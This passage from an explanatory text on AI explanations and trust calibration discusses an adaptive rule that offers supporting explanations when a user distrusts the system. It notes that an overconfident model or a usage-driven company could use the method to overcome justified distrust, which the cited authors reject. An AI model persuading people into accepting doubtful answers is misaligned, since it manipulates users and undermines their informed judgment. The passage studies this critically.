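This feature of the simulation favours the adaptive system. Mistakes by real systems are often related. If a system has misread three rashes on dark skin, it will probably misread the fourth, so an explanation that restores a doctor's trust in it on such cases would remove a justified doubt. The same would be true if she distrusted the system because it was out of date, or because its developer had an interest in a particular answer.

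The adaptive rule depends on the system's perceived reliability, not on whether the system is in fact reliable, so it selects the column but not the row in the table at the start of the section. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a better rule might depend on whether people's trust matches the system's abilities, and on how confident the system and the user are. For example, the system could offer a supporting explanation when trust is low but its answer is very likely to be right, and none when the answer is doubtful.

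Such a rule needs an accurate estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right, which language models do not always provide. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to its answer even when the answer was wrong. A system that is confident in a wrong answer would offer its most persuasive help when distrust would otherwise keep the user from accepting that answer.

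Developers may also have their own reasons to prefer one kind of error. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling a diagnostic assistant may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis. A company that earns money each time people use its system might worry more about rejection, and could use the same method to overcome even justified distrust. Srinivasan and Thomason reject such uses and recommend telling people that the system is tracking their trust.

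Information about accuracy can raise or lower perceived reliability towards the actual level, whereas a supporting explanation mostly raises it. People need this information in ordinary use, since Jones and colleagues' students followed good and bad advisers about equally often when nobody told them the correct answers. But knowing the overall accuracy may not be enough. The students who solved visual puzzles had read that the AI system was right about 76% of the time, yet they got only half of the puzzles right after seeing its predictions. To decide which answers to accept, a user also needs either a trustworthy estimate of how likely each answer is to be right or an explanation that she can check.
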